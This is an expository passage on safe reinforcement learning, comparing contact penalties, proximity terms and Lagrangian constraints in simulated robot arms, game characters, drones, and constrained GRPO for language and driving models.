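This function is flat outside the pillar, so it penalises a path 1 mm from the surface no more than a path 10 cm away. The closer path is shorter, and since every step also incurs a penalty, the best collision-free path is the shortest one, which lies against the pillar.

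A larger penalty does not change this. If the pillar never moves or grows, a path just outside it has zero probability of a crash, which is below the accepted risk $g/C$ however large $C$ is.

In Hao's simulation, the contact penalty also discourages paths just off the surface. The pillars drift and the agent's actions are partly random during training, so a path right at the surface sometimes ends in contact. This may be why the arms trained with only a contact penalty kept an average minimum clearance of 9.6 mm rather than zero.

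That was enough for the pillars they had trained with, where safe success was 92.5%. But a policy that cannot observe the pillars takes the same path whatever their size, so each extra millimetre of radius removes a millimetre of clearance. Safe success fell to 69.3% at a radius of 3.5 cm, 32.9% at 4 cm and 9.5% at 5.5 cm.

### A penalty for coming close

Hao's remedy is a proximity term, which starts to cost the agent something before contact. With clearances in metres, it is

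$$P = \sum_{i\,:\,d_i < 0.08} \left(\frac{0.08 - \max(d_i, 0)}{0.08}\right)^2$$

The sum covers the pillars less than 8 cm away, and it applies only while the tip is below the top of the pillars. The agent loses $1.5P$ at every step. Next to a single pillar, the penalty is 1.5 points per step at the surface, 0.375 at 4 cm, 0.02 at 7 cm and zero from 8 cm outwards.

The best path now keeps some distance from the obstacle, though less than 8 cm. Moving from 4 to 5 cm away reduces the penalty by 0.16 points per step, while moving from 7 to 8 cm reduces it by only 0.02. At some point an extra centimetre of clearance saves fewer points than the longer path loses, so going wider lowers the total reward. Hao's arms settled at an average minimum clearance of 4.79 cm.

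The literature calls such a term a potential field, but it is not potential-based shaping, because Hao's arm loses points for every step near the pillar and does not regain them when it leaves. Three steps at 4 cm permanently lower its total reward by 1.125 points, which is how the term changes the best policy.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a potential-based proximity term, which gives back the penalty for approaching an obstacle when the agent moves away. Their agent crosses a strip of lava on a small grid through a single opening, and they lowered the potential of the squares next to the lava. This made no detectable difference to learning. Early in training, 56% of episodes ended in the lava with the proximity term and 53% without it. The uncertainty is wide, with ten runs per version, but the result is what the theory predicts.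 Because the potential is usually set to zero wherever an episode ends, even an agent that steps into the lava gets the penalty back.

With Hao's term, safe success was 94.3% for pillars with radii of 3 to 4.5 cm and 89.4% at 5.5 cm. The arm kept to the same path when the pillars were thicker, about 78 mm from the centre of the nearest one, which left 22.9 mm of clearance at the largest radius. It would presumably fail too if the pillars grew by more than the buffer.

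The term also removed collisions earlier in training. Half of the 30 runs had stopped colliding for good by the first check, after 15,000 steps. With only a contact penalty, the median time to stop colliding was at least 120,000 steps, and nine runs were still colliding when training ended at 150,000.

### Raising the contact penalty instead

The original penalty for contact, only 0.2 points per step, may have been too low. Hao retrained the contact-only version with penalties of 5 and 10, ten runs each. At 10, the penalty for a single step inside a pillar is twice the reward for reaching the goal.

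| Reward | Contact penalty | Runs | Minimum clearance | Safe success, 3 cm | Safe success, 4 cm | Safe success, 5.5 cm | Runs with at least 50% at 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact only | 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| Contact only | 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Contact only | 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| With proximity term | 0.2 | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

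Making the penalty 25 times as large did not change the clearance, and making it 50 times as large raised the average, but unevenly across runs. Hao reports that the larger penalties produced a margin in only one or two of ten runs. That figure comes from the last column, which counts runs that still succeeded at least half the time with the thickest pillars. However, three of the ten runs with a penalty of 10 kept a clearance of more than 20 mm.

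The penalty of 10 reduced the collision rate with the 3 cm pillars from 6.5% to 1.0%. The arm got better at not touching the pillars it had trained with, but the designer had wanted it to keep its distance from them.

Hao accepts that a larger penalty than the two tested might do better, but points out that a very large one might overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal.

### Is the reward really to blame?

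To test whether the arm collided because it could not observe the pillars, Hao trained 20 more runs of each version with the pillars' positions and the current clearance added to the observation. With only the contact penalty, the arm still collided in 13.5% of attempts at the training radius and 83.1% at the largest. These rates were not significantly different from those of the arms that could not observe the pillars. With the proximity term, the collision rate never exceeded 1.2%. Hao suspects that the contact penalty was too small to make a detour worthwhile, but he did not test this.

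The choice of learning algorithm made little difference either. With two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, the contact-only arms succeeded safely in 99% and 100% of attempts at the training radius, and in 3% and 5% at the largest radius. With the proximity term, arms trained with either algorithm succeeded safely in at least 85% of attempts at every pillar size. At the training radius, however, they did worse with the term than without it, mainly because two of the 20 runs with each algorithm failed to reach the goal in most attempts.

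A better objection is that the pillars didn't vary in size during training. If they had, a path that cleared a 3 cm pillar by 1 cm would sometimes have hit a larger one, and the contact penalty alone would have favoured a wider path. Hao left out this variation because he wanted to test the arm on sizes not used in training. His results show that a contact penalty produces only as much clearance as the training conditions make necessary. A designer who knows how much the obstacles will vary can put that variation into the simulator. A proximity term is more useful when she doesn't know this, although she still has to guess how large a buffer will be enough.

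Hao did not compare his term with constrained methods, which keep a cost under a limit. If the cost counts only contacts, a limit on it should leave the same gap, since an arm that passes close to the training pillars without touching them has a cost of zero. To close the gap, the cost would have to count the steps the arm spends too close to a pillar. Barrier functions, which correct unsafe actions while the robot is running, require the obstacle's position, which this arm does not have.

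The simulation also leaves out much of what makes a real arm dangerous. Only the tip can collide, so the elbow could sweep through a pillar without penalty, and the pillars don't stop the arm as real ones would. The collision rates are useful for comparing reward functions, but they provide little evidence of how safe a physical Panda would be.

### From steering robots to rewarding them

Artificial potential fields are much older than their use in rewards. Khatib proposed them in 1986 as a way to steer a robot directly, without any learning. The goal attracts the robot and each obstacle repels it, and the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. In the version that Hao programmed for comparison, the repulsion at clearance $d$ is

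$$F_{\text{rep}} = K\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{d_0}\right)\frac{1}{d^2} \quad \text{for } 0 < d < d_0$$

with $d_0$ = 8 cm. The force is zero at 8 cm and grows without limit as the robot approaches the surface. Given the true position and radius of the pillars, this planner never touched them. It reached 90% of the goals at every pillar size, and the missing 10% had nothing to do with the pillars, since it missed as many with the repulsion switched off. But its paths were 1.22 to 1.46 m long, compared with 0.57 m for the learned policy.

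Researchers have since used the same potential fields in reward functions. *Learning Contact-aware CPG-based Locomotion in a Soft Snake Robot* (2021) rewards a snake-like robot for moving along the combined field, and *Path Planning Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) describes including potential fields in the reward as a widely adopted strategy.

A robot steered by potential fields always moves in the locally best direction, so it can get stuck where attraction and repulsion cancel. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that such a planner may fail to find a path even when one exists. Narrow corridors are especially difficult because both walls repel the robot at once. According to *Formal-language-theoretic Optimal Path Planning For Accommodation of Amortized Uncertainties and Dynamic Effects* (2010), the robot may then weave from side to side or not get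 through.

A reinforcement-learning agent is less prone to this trap because it maximises return over the whole trip, so it can accept penalties on one stretch to reach greater rewards later. Those penalties still reduce its return, and in a narrow gap the obstacles on both sides add to them.

### Gaps the agent will not enter

Hao's pillars illustrate this. The gap between them is 64 mm wide during training, so a tip passing through it can stay at most about 32 mm from both pillars. In the middle, it loses 0.54 points per step for each pillar, or about 1.1 in total, which is more than 20 times the time penalty. The policies with the proximity term averaged 47.9 mm of clearance, so most of their paths must have gone around the pair. Going around was easy here, but in many buildings the gap is the only way through.

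In *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis* (2012), a robot received +1 for entering a goal area and −1 for coming too close to a wall (within 50 cm in the real-robot data). In an experiment with two rooms joined by a corridor, the method failed when the punished distance was too large. The goal's value did not spread into the other room, so a robot there had no learned value to guide it towards the corridor. The suggested cause is that the punished zones along the corridor blocked the value from spreading.

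Staying put may even have maximized the robot's reward. If reaching the goal gives a one-time reward of +1 and the penalty zones from both walls meet in the middle of the corridor, the penalties for just two steps through it exceed the reward for the goal. A contact penalty would not have had this effect, since a robot can drive down the middle of a corridor without touching anything.

Some designers add another term to compensate. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a 12-component navigation reward that combines a quadratic proximity penalty with a bonus for steering towards the wider side, to keep the robot centred in bottlenecks. The extra term may well work, but it adds another weight to tune.

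### What the clearance costs

Keeping clear of the obstacle slows the agent even where there is plenty of room. Hao's arms travelled 0.57 m on average with the proximity term and 0.48 m without it, about 19% further. The arms with the term also failed to reach the goal in 5.7% of attempts at the training radius, although they touched nothing. Most of these failures were at the far edge of the goal area, which the contact-only arms reached without trouble. Hao did not find the cause.

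In simulated drone racing, a safety penalty made crashes much rarer and laps only slightly slower, which is a very good trade for most purposes. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone to fly through gates that shifted from one race to the next, and penalised it for approaching a gate off its centre line. Over 1,000 test tracks, the crash rate fell from 2.5% to 0.8%, or to 0.6% when the penalty began further from the gate. Lap times on the standard track rose from 8.32 seconds to 8.42 and 8.48 respectively, an increase of 1 to 2%.

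In *Time-optimal Flight in Cluttered Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a drone to fly through a simulated forest, with a collision penalty of 30 and a proximity term that grew as the drone neared an obstacle. The drone crashed in 2% of flights without the proximity term and in none with it. They write that the term lengthens flights, so they also apply a penalty for total time at the end of each flight. Without this time penalty, the flight took 8.57 seconds instead of 7.31. The collision penalty alone did fairly well here, probably because the drone was tested in the same forest it had trained in. Hao's two versions were likewise about equal on the pillars they had trained with.

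The effect of a penalty depends heavily on its weight. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an arm within 10 cm of an obstacle loses as much reward per step as it gains by moving 2 cm closer to its goal. An arm that advances more than 2 cm per step therefore still gains reward overall while it passes close to the obstacle.

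Hao tested a lower and a higher value of the weight, with ten runs per setting. Halving the weight to 0.75 reduced the clearance to 25 mm, and safe success with the thickest pillars fell to 52%. Doubling it to 3 increased the clearance to 68 mm and nearly eliminated collisions, but the average path grew to 0.76 m, and in three of the ten runs the arm never learned to reach the goal.

The reward was probably not the problem in those three runs. An arm that hovers 30 cm from the goal for all 100 steps loses 35 points, far more than it would lose by taking a wide detour. Reaching the goal was still the better policy, but training failed to find it, perhaps because early attempts to pass the pillars now lost so many points.

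Writing 5 cm into a proximity term like this won't give a designer 5 cm of clearance. Hao wrote 8 cm and got 4.8 cm, and the same setting gave anything from 2.5 to 6.8 cm depending on the term's weight. The term makes the reward measure the right thing, but the designer still has to find the weight by training an arm and measuring how far it stays from the pillars.

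## Game characters given limits on behaviour instead of penalties

Hao tuned a single weight by trial, which is manageable, but a game character often has to follow several preferences at once, and each adds another weight to tune. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) worked on this problem with the game company Ubisoft. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, they proposed that the designer set a limit for each preference, such as "in lava at most 1% of the time", and let the training algorithm find the weights.

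### 343 sets of weights and no good policy

Their test character has to reach a green tile in a small arena. It earns 1 for reaching the tile and a small shaping reward for getting closer. The designer also wants it to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and keep its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. The usual approach subtracts a penalty on every step that goes against a preference:

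$$R' = R - w_{\text{look}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{not looking}] - w_{\text{lava}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{in lava}] - w_{\text{energy}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{low energy}]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues tried seven values between 0.1 and 10 for each weight and trained an agent for 3 million steps with every combination. That took 7 runs with one preference, 49 with two and 343 with three.

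When looking at the marker was the only preference, all seven agents looked at it often enough, and those with weights up to 2 also did well at reaching the tile. With the lava preference added, only two of 49 agents satisfied both preferences and did well at reaching the tile. One had weights of 0.1 for looking and 2 for lava, and the other had 0.25 and 1. With all three preferences, none of the 343 agents satisfied them all and reliably reached the tile.

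The difficulty depends on the behaviour each weight controls as well as on the number of weights. A character can look at a marker while walking almost anywhere, but lava gets in its way, which means that far fewer weights for lava give good behaviour.

The search may have missed good weights, so the result is somewhat weaker than it sounds. Neighbouring values on the grid differed by roughly a factor of two, each combination got a single run, and its 3 million steps may have been too few for an agent with three preferences. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would help, although for some problems no fixed weights work at all. Even so, the search used just over a billion training steps on the three-preference case without producing a usable character.

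### Limits stated as a share of time

In a constrained Markov decision process, a cost can be any number. Roy and colleagues allow only indicator costs, which are 1 on steps where the character does what the designer wants to restrict and 0 otherwise.

This makes the limit much easier to choose. The standard limit applies to the expected discounted sum of a cost, written $J_C(\pi)$. In a 100-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factors add up to about 63.4. A character that spends a steady 1% of its time in lava has an expected discounted cost of about 0.63, and few designers would think of writing down 0.63. Dividing by 63.4 turns the cost back into a share of time. In practice, Roy and colleagues simply average the cost over the last $N$ steps and compare that average with the limit $d$:

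$$\tilde J_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(s_i, a_i) \le d$$

A limit of 0.01 now means 1% of steps. In earlier work, the costs were harder to interpret, so researchers first had to train an agent without limits to see what range of costs was normal.

The same form covers behaviour the designer wants to encourage. "Look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes a cost of 1 for each step spent looking elsewhere, with a limit of 10% of steps.

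### How training finds the weight

The Lagrangian method combines the reward and the $K$ costs into one function:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

$J_R$ is the expected return, and each $\lambda_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training adjusts the policy to maximise $\mathcal{L}$ and the multipliers to minimise it. When the policy breaks a limit, the bracket is positive, so raising that limit's multiplier lowers $\mathcal{L}$, while lowering the multiplier has this effect when the policy stays strictly within the limit.

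The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. To improve the policy, it holds the multipliers fixed and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward

$$R(s,a) - \sum_k \lambda_k\, C_k(s,a)$$

The limits $d_k$ drop out because the policy cannot change them. The algorithm then measures how often the new policy incurs each cost and moves each multiplier by a step of size $\beta$:

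$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \beta\,(\tilde J_{C_k} - d_k)\big)$$

Suppose the lava limit is 1%, the multiplier starts at 0.5 and $\beta = 10$. The character first spends 8% of its time in lava, so the multiplier rises by $10 \times 0.07$, to 1.2. Each step in lava now subtracts 1.2 points instead of 0.5. After more training, the character spends 3% of its time in lava, and the multiplier rises by 0.2 to 1.4. At the next check the share is 0.5%, so the multiplier falls by 0.05 to 1.35, and the character can focus slightly more on the tile.

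The multiplier stops changing when the character spends exactly 1% of its time in lava. If the character has no reason to enter lava, the multiplier falls to zero and the limit has no effect. The character still receives a penalty for each violation, but training determines the size of the penalty.

A strict limit lets the multiplier rise much faster than it can fall. In this example, a single update could raise it by as much as 9.9, if the character spent all its time in lava, but could never lower it by more than 0.1. A multiplier that overshoots therefore takes a long time to come down, and until it does, the character is more cautious than the designer asked for. If the limit is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because the time spent in lava can't be negative.

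Roy and colleagues found that overshoot got worse when they updated the multipliers very often from a large store of past experience. Much of that experience came from older policies, so the multipliers kept responding to violations that the agent may already have stopped committing. They settled on updating the multipliers once every 2,000 steps, using only data from those steps. They also trained separate networks to predict the future reward and each future cost, so that changing a multiplier did not suddenly change what any network had to predict.

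### A limit the agent cannot keep

The multiplier keeps rising as long as the agent breaks a limit. Roy and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving a character an impossible limit, never touching the ground, and replacing it with an achievable one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the policy was changing wildly with each update. The networks' predictions diverged and performance collapsed. An achievable limit can cause the same problem if the agent takes a long time to discover how to keep it.

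They fixed this by making the weights add up to 1. Each limit has an adjustable number $z_k$, and a softmax function converts these numbers into multipliers:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k$$

The constant $a_0$ is a placeholder for the reward, whose weight is $\lambda_0$. With one limit and $a_0 = 0$, the limit and the reward each have a weight of 0.5 at $z = 0$. At $z = 3$, the weights are about 0.95 for the limit and 0.05 for the reward, and at $z = 10$ the limit outweighs the reward by about 22,000 to 1. A limit can still dominate training when necessary, but the combined signal stays the same size. Training remained stable in the test with the impossible limit.

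### A character that keeps its limits and goes nowhere

The weights are normalised to sum to one, so the reward's weight is one minus the total weight of the limits. With five limits and all the adjustable numbers equal, the reward's weight is one sixth, and it shrinks further as the agent breaks limits.

Roy and colleagues trained a character in the arena with five limits on its behaviour. It could spend at most 10% of its time looking away from the marker, 40% off the ground, and 1% each in lava, above a speed limit and low on energy. A character trained without limits learned to reach the tile very quickly but broke all five. The character with limits learned to keep them but failed at the task entirely. It settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking some of the limits.

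The remedy was to make success a limit as well, by requiring the character to reach the tile in at least 99% of episodes. A character that stays put now breaks this limit, so the weight on success rises until heading for the tile becomes worthwhile. With this addition, the character learned to reach the tile and satisfied all five limits.

A success limit alone gives as little guidance as a reward paid only at the goal, however, and the shaping reward that would help may have almost no weight left. Roy and colleagues therefore let the reward borrow the success multiplier whenever that is larger:

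$$\tilde\lambda_0 = \max(\lambda_0,\ \lambda_{\text{success}})$$

If the reward's own weight has shrunk to 0.02 and the success multiplier is 0.4, the reward gets a weight of 0.4. Once the character succeeds often enough, the success multiplier falls and the reward returns to its own weight. This is called a bootstrap constraint. In a test, the character learned the task much faster with it, first getting better at reaching the tile and then reducing the remaining violations.

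### From one limit to a larger world

When given only one of the five limits, the agents kept to it and solved the task. Each limit was tested in a separate experiment of 3 million steps, with five training runs. The limit on time off the ground barely slowed the agents down, while the lava limit made the task much harder.

Roy and colleagues trained agents with all five limits and the bootstrap constraint for 10 million steps each, again in five runs. That is about a hundredth of the steps the grid search used on three preferences. The comparison is not entirely fair to fixed weights, since no agent in the grid search trained for more than 3 million steps. But the constrained method also didn't require the designer to guess penalty weights. It also worked with a different learning algorithm, TD3.

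They then moved to a much larger game world with multi-storey buildings, mountains, tunnels, lava and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. They dropped the speed limit, leaving four limits, and made the lava limit ten times stricter, at 0.1% of the time. They required success in only 80% of episodes. After up to 50 million steps, the character completed the task and stayed within its limits. This is good evidence that the method can work in something close to a real game, though the designers still had to choose settings such as how fast the multipliers change.

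### What a limit on an average allows

A share of time is a natural way to specify how often a character should look at a marker, but an awkward way to specify "avoid collisions". In a 200-step episode, a 1% limit allows two steps of contact, so a character could hit a wall in every episode and still stay within the limit.

To allow one step of contact in every hundred such episodes, the designer would have to set a limit of 0.005% of steps. Only about one in ten batches of 2,000 steps would then contain a contact, so the multiplier would fall slightly after nine batches and jump after the tenth. Marzari and colleagues later combined Lagrangian training with restarts near past collisions.

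Because the limit applies to an average, the agent can also avoid lava in 99 episodes and spend the whole of the hundredth in it. The characters in the arena could observe how often they had violated each preference so far in the episode, so a character could in principle have committed fewer violations early on and more later.

The method does not protect the agent during training, because the multiplier rises only after the agent has broken the limit. Much of the research on constrained reinforcement learning tries to keep the agent safe while it explores, but Roy and colleagues were interested in the final behaviour, and a game character can fall into lava a few thousand times without causing harm. A robot learning in a real building would need a method that also keeps it safe during training.

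In his later doctoral thesis, Roy also described two drawbacks of constraints. Training takes longer, because the weights have to adapt while the policy is learning, and some behaviour is hard to express as a yes-or-no test on each step. In his experience, the extra training is less of a burden than redesigning a reward several times, and he recommends constraints as the default. He did not measure the difference, but the grid search makes it plausible.

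### A robot task made only of limits

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and removed the reward. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels, and it has to stand up from a random pose. They described the task entirely through constraints. The legs must end in the right position, the robot must not fall, its body must not touch the floor, its hip joints must turn no faster than 2 radians per second, and it must finish level. The agent maximises the sum of these constraint terms, weighted by the Lagrange multipliers.

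Some of these constraints apply only at the last step of an attempt. Since a fall ends the attempt, limiting falls at the last step limits the share of attempts that end in a fall. A designer could limit collisions the same way, which avoids the problem with shares of time.

For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues trained agents with five hand-written rewards, and none of these agents got the robot upright. An agent trained with only the pose and fall constraints succeeded. The comparison was weak, because all five rewards used the same penalty of 1 for falling and differed mainly in how they rewarded the pose. The researchers acknowledge that some other reward might have worked. A policy they trained in simulation with all five constraints stood the real robot up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

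The results also show that enforcing one limit can make another harder to meet. With the constraint on touching the floor added, contact fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the joints' top speed rose from 3.0 to 8.9 radians per second. Adding the speed constraint brought top speed down to 1.1, but contact rose to 1.0%. With all five constraints, contact was 0.6% and top speed was 1.7. The limit on contact was zero, so the final policy still broke it slightly. These are averages of ten runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

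Some tasks have no natural limit to use as a constraint. Ishihara and colleagues give the example of walking as fast as possible, and suggest keeping a reward for such tasks. An agent trained only with constraints gets no training signal to improve once it satisfies all of them.

### A drone that was safer with a smaller weight

Fixing the penalty from the start at the value the multiplier eventually settles on may not produce the same behaviour as adjusting the multiplier during training. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. They trained a simulated drone to fly to a target among four thick pillars. Their simulator is differentiable, meaning that it can calculate directly how a small change in the policy would change the flight, so the agent does not have to learn this by trial and error.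 The multiplier works as it does in the game.

One experiment compared a learned multiplier with three fixed ones on 10,240 flights, each with an obstacle in the way. The task cost measures how badly the drone tracks its desired speed and how roughly it flies. The safety cost rises as the drone gets closer to a pillar.

| Weight on safety | Flights with a collision | Flights reaching the goal | Task cost | Safety cost |
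|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 99.2% | 100% | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| Fixed at 16 | 8.7% | 67.9% | 6.76 | 0.45 |
| Fixed at 32 | 0.3% | 19.4% | 12.05 | 0.50 |
| Learned, final value 2.29 | 0.4% | 100% | 1.17 | 0.57 |

The drone with a fixed weight of 4 flew straight through the simulated pillars, while the drone whose weight settled at 2.29 almost always went around them. The smaller weight cannot be the reason, because if training always found the best policy, raising the weight on safety would lower the safety cost or leave it unchanged.

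The table suggests that training with fixed weights failed to find the best policy. At a weight of 4, the fixed-weight drone's weighted total is $0.34 + 4 \times 1.12$, or about 4.8, where lower is better. The drone with the learned weight would score $1.17 + 4 \times 0.57$, or about 3.5. It also beats the drones trained with weights of 16 and 32 when scored at those weights. These sums are approximate because the training objective put extra emphasis on the worst flights, but the differences are large.

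So the fixed weights were not necessarily wrong, and the learned multiplier may have helped mainly by guiding training past poor solutions. It started at 8 and changed as the drone learned. Tan and colleagues did not test which part of this progression mattered, or report how much the results varied between training runs. A designer who used 2.29 from this experiment as a fixed penalty might well get a drone that flies through pillars.

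A drone trained with a different fixed penalty, taken from an earlier drone system called B2N, was safer still. It reached every goal without a collision and kept at least 66 cm from the pillars in 95% of flights, but its task cost was higher, at 1.70. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of pillars and put them closer together, its success rate fell to 58%, compared with 99% for the drone with the learned weight. Neither drone was safe in this harder test, since both went well inside a pillar in the worst 5% of flights.

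The learned-weight drone's low collision rate understates how often a drone of ordinary size would hit a pillar, because Tan and colleagues count a collision only when the drone's centre of mass enters one. In 5% of flights, the centre came within 1.8 cm of a pillar or went inside it, and any drone of ordinary size would have hit the pillar at that distance. Tan and colleagues suggest adding a margin by making the pillars larger in the policy's observations.

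### Limiting the worst moment of a flight

Tan and colleagues also dealt with the problem that an average can hide a crash. Instead of adding up the safety cost $c_t$ over the $T$ steps of a flight, they combine it with a function called log-mean-exp:

$$C = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e^{\kappa c_t}\right)$$

The exponential makes large costs count far more than small ones, so with a large $\kappa$ the result is close to the highest cost of the flight. They used $\kappa = 20$ to combine costs over time. Suppose one 300-step flight stays 58 cm from the pillars, at a cost of 0.1 per step, and another has no cost except during five steps deep inside a pillar, at 1.5 per step. The sums are 30 and 7.5, so under a limit on the total, the safe flight would count as four times worse. Log-mean-exp gives 0.1 for the safe flight and about 1.3 for the other.

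Tan and colleagues checked this on real policies by measuring how well each score separated flights with a collision from flights without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Log-mean-exp reached 0.998 and the sum 0.697. CGPO, another constrained method, limits the sum, and its limit was very hard to set. With a limit of 5, the drone reached the goal in 10% of flights. With 40, it reached the goal in 98% but collided in 93%.

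The shape of the cost also affects whether the multiplier settles. A cost that grew without bound inside a pillar and almost vanished outside it made the multiplier rise throughout training, because each violation raised it a lot and safe flights barely lowered it. The multiplier did settle with a cost that levelled off inside the pillar and faded gradually outside it.

Even then, the drone's average safety cost on the test flights was 0.57, above its limit of 0.35, which corresponds to a steady clearance of about 26 cm. The training flights probably included easier routes. Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training keeps returning to policies that almost satisfy the limit. The proof applies to the conditions of training, and one of its assumptions is that training cannot get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit.

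### Limits for language and driving models

Girgis, who worked on the game characters, later applied the same ideas to much larger models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) builds on GRPO, a widely used method for fine-tuning language models. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The constrained version keeps the indicator costs, the limits stated as rates and the normalised multipliers from the 2022 work. The rates now count whole outputs instead of steps, so a 1% limit on collisions means that at most one drive in a hundred may include a collision.

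Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the balance between the reward and the costs if the algorithm combines them first. Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.9 and collisions have a weight of 0.1. In one group, the drives earn similar rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but half of them crash, which gives the collision cost a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward then contributes $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$ and collisions contribute $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so collisions count for slightly more despite having a ninth of the weight. In a group with fewer crashes, the balance shifts back towards the reward, so the multipliers no longer control how much each term counts. Girgis and colleagues fix this by standardising the reward and each cost separately and then applying the weights.

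In a small grid world with lava and a battery, the correction made training more stable across five runs. When the reward and costs were combined first, violations fell almost to zero and stayed there, while the corrected version let them rise towards the permitted 1%. Girgis and colleagues count this as an improvement because the agent was using the violations it was allowed. A designer who meant 1% as the worst acceptable rate might prefer the uncorrected version, which avoided lava more reliably.

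They also fine-tuned language models of three sizes on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and setting limits that required the answers to be correct and properly formatted. The largest model got 88.7% of problems right, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, a fixed-weight method that made the answers much shorter. Like the success constraint in the game, the correctness limit stops the model from collecting easy reward while neglecting the task.

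The driving experiment is closer to "avoid collisions". Girgis and colleagues took a model that had learned from human driving and trained it further with three limits. At least 99% of drives had to avoid at-fault collisions, at least 99% had to stay on the drivable area, and at least 99% had to go in the right direction. The table shows results on recorded test scenes that the benchmark's makers chose for their difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian is an older constrained method that trains a separate network to predict future reward and cost.

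| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| GRPO, hand-tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress but drove worse than before the extra training. The limits prevented this decline in driving, and constrained GRPO had the best overall score, but most of its gain came from staying on the road, and its collision rate hardly improved. PPO-Lagrangian avoided more collisions but made slower progress, so a designer who cares mainly about collisions would probably choose it.

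Neither method reached 99% collision avoidance in these scenes. In a further set of synthetic scenes testing recovery from unusual positions, constrained GRPO avoided at-fault collisions in 85.3% of cases and PPO-Lagrangian in 89.5%. The multipliers respond only to violations in the training scenes, so a designer who requires 99% still has to measure how often the car crashes in other scenes.

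## When one penalty is enough and when no set of weights works

Adjusting weights during training takes longer than training with fixed ones, so a designer would like to know when a fixed penalty is enough. The answer depends on the preference. A penalty can make an agent avoid a state altogether, and for preferences of this kind *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a single reward with a suitable penalty is enough to solve tasks safely. A penalty is poorly suited to making an agent spend a third of its time somewhere. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) deals with preferences of this second kind and concludes that there are tasks, some of them simple, that no weighting of rewards can specify.

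### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a robot can stand still forever and earn nothing, or drive towards a ledge, earn 1 point per step for ten steps, and fall off. After the fall it loses $C$ points at every step, forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the ten steps of driving add 9.6 points to the discounted return, and the penalties subtract $90.4C$. A robot that maximises its return therefore drives off the ledge if $C$ is below about 0.106 and stands still if $C$ is larger.

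Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a general threshold from this comparison. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a crash but leads to one whatever the agent does, like that of a car too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. An unsafe action is one that leads to a crash or to an irrecoverable state. Let $H$ be the largest number of steps by which an unsafe action can precede the crash, and let all ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. At best, an unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on, for a discounted total of

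$$\frac{(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C}{1-\gamma}$$

At worst, a safe action followed by other safe actions earns $r_{\min}$ forever, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The agent always prefers the safe action if the first value is below the second:

$$(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C < r_{\min}$$

Solving for $C$ gives the threshold:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

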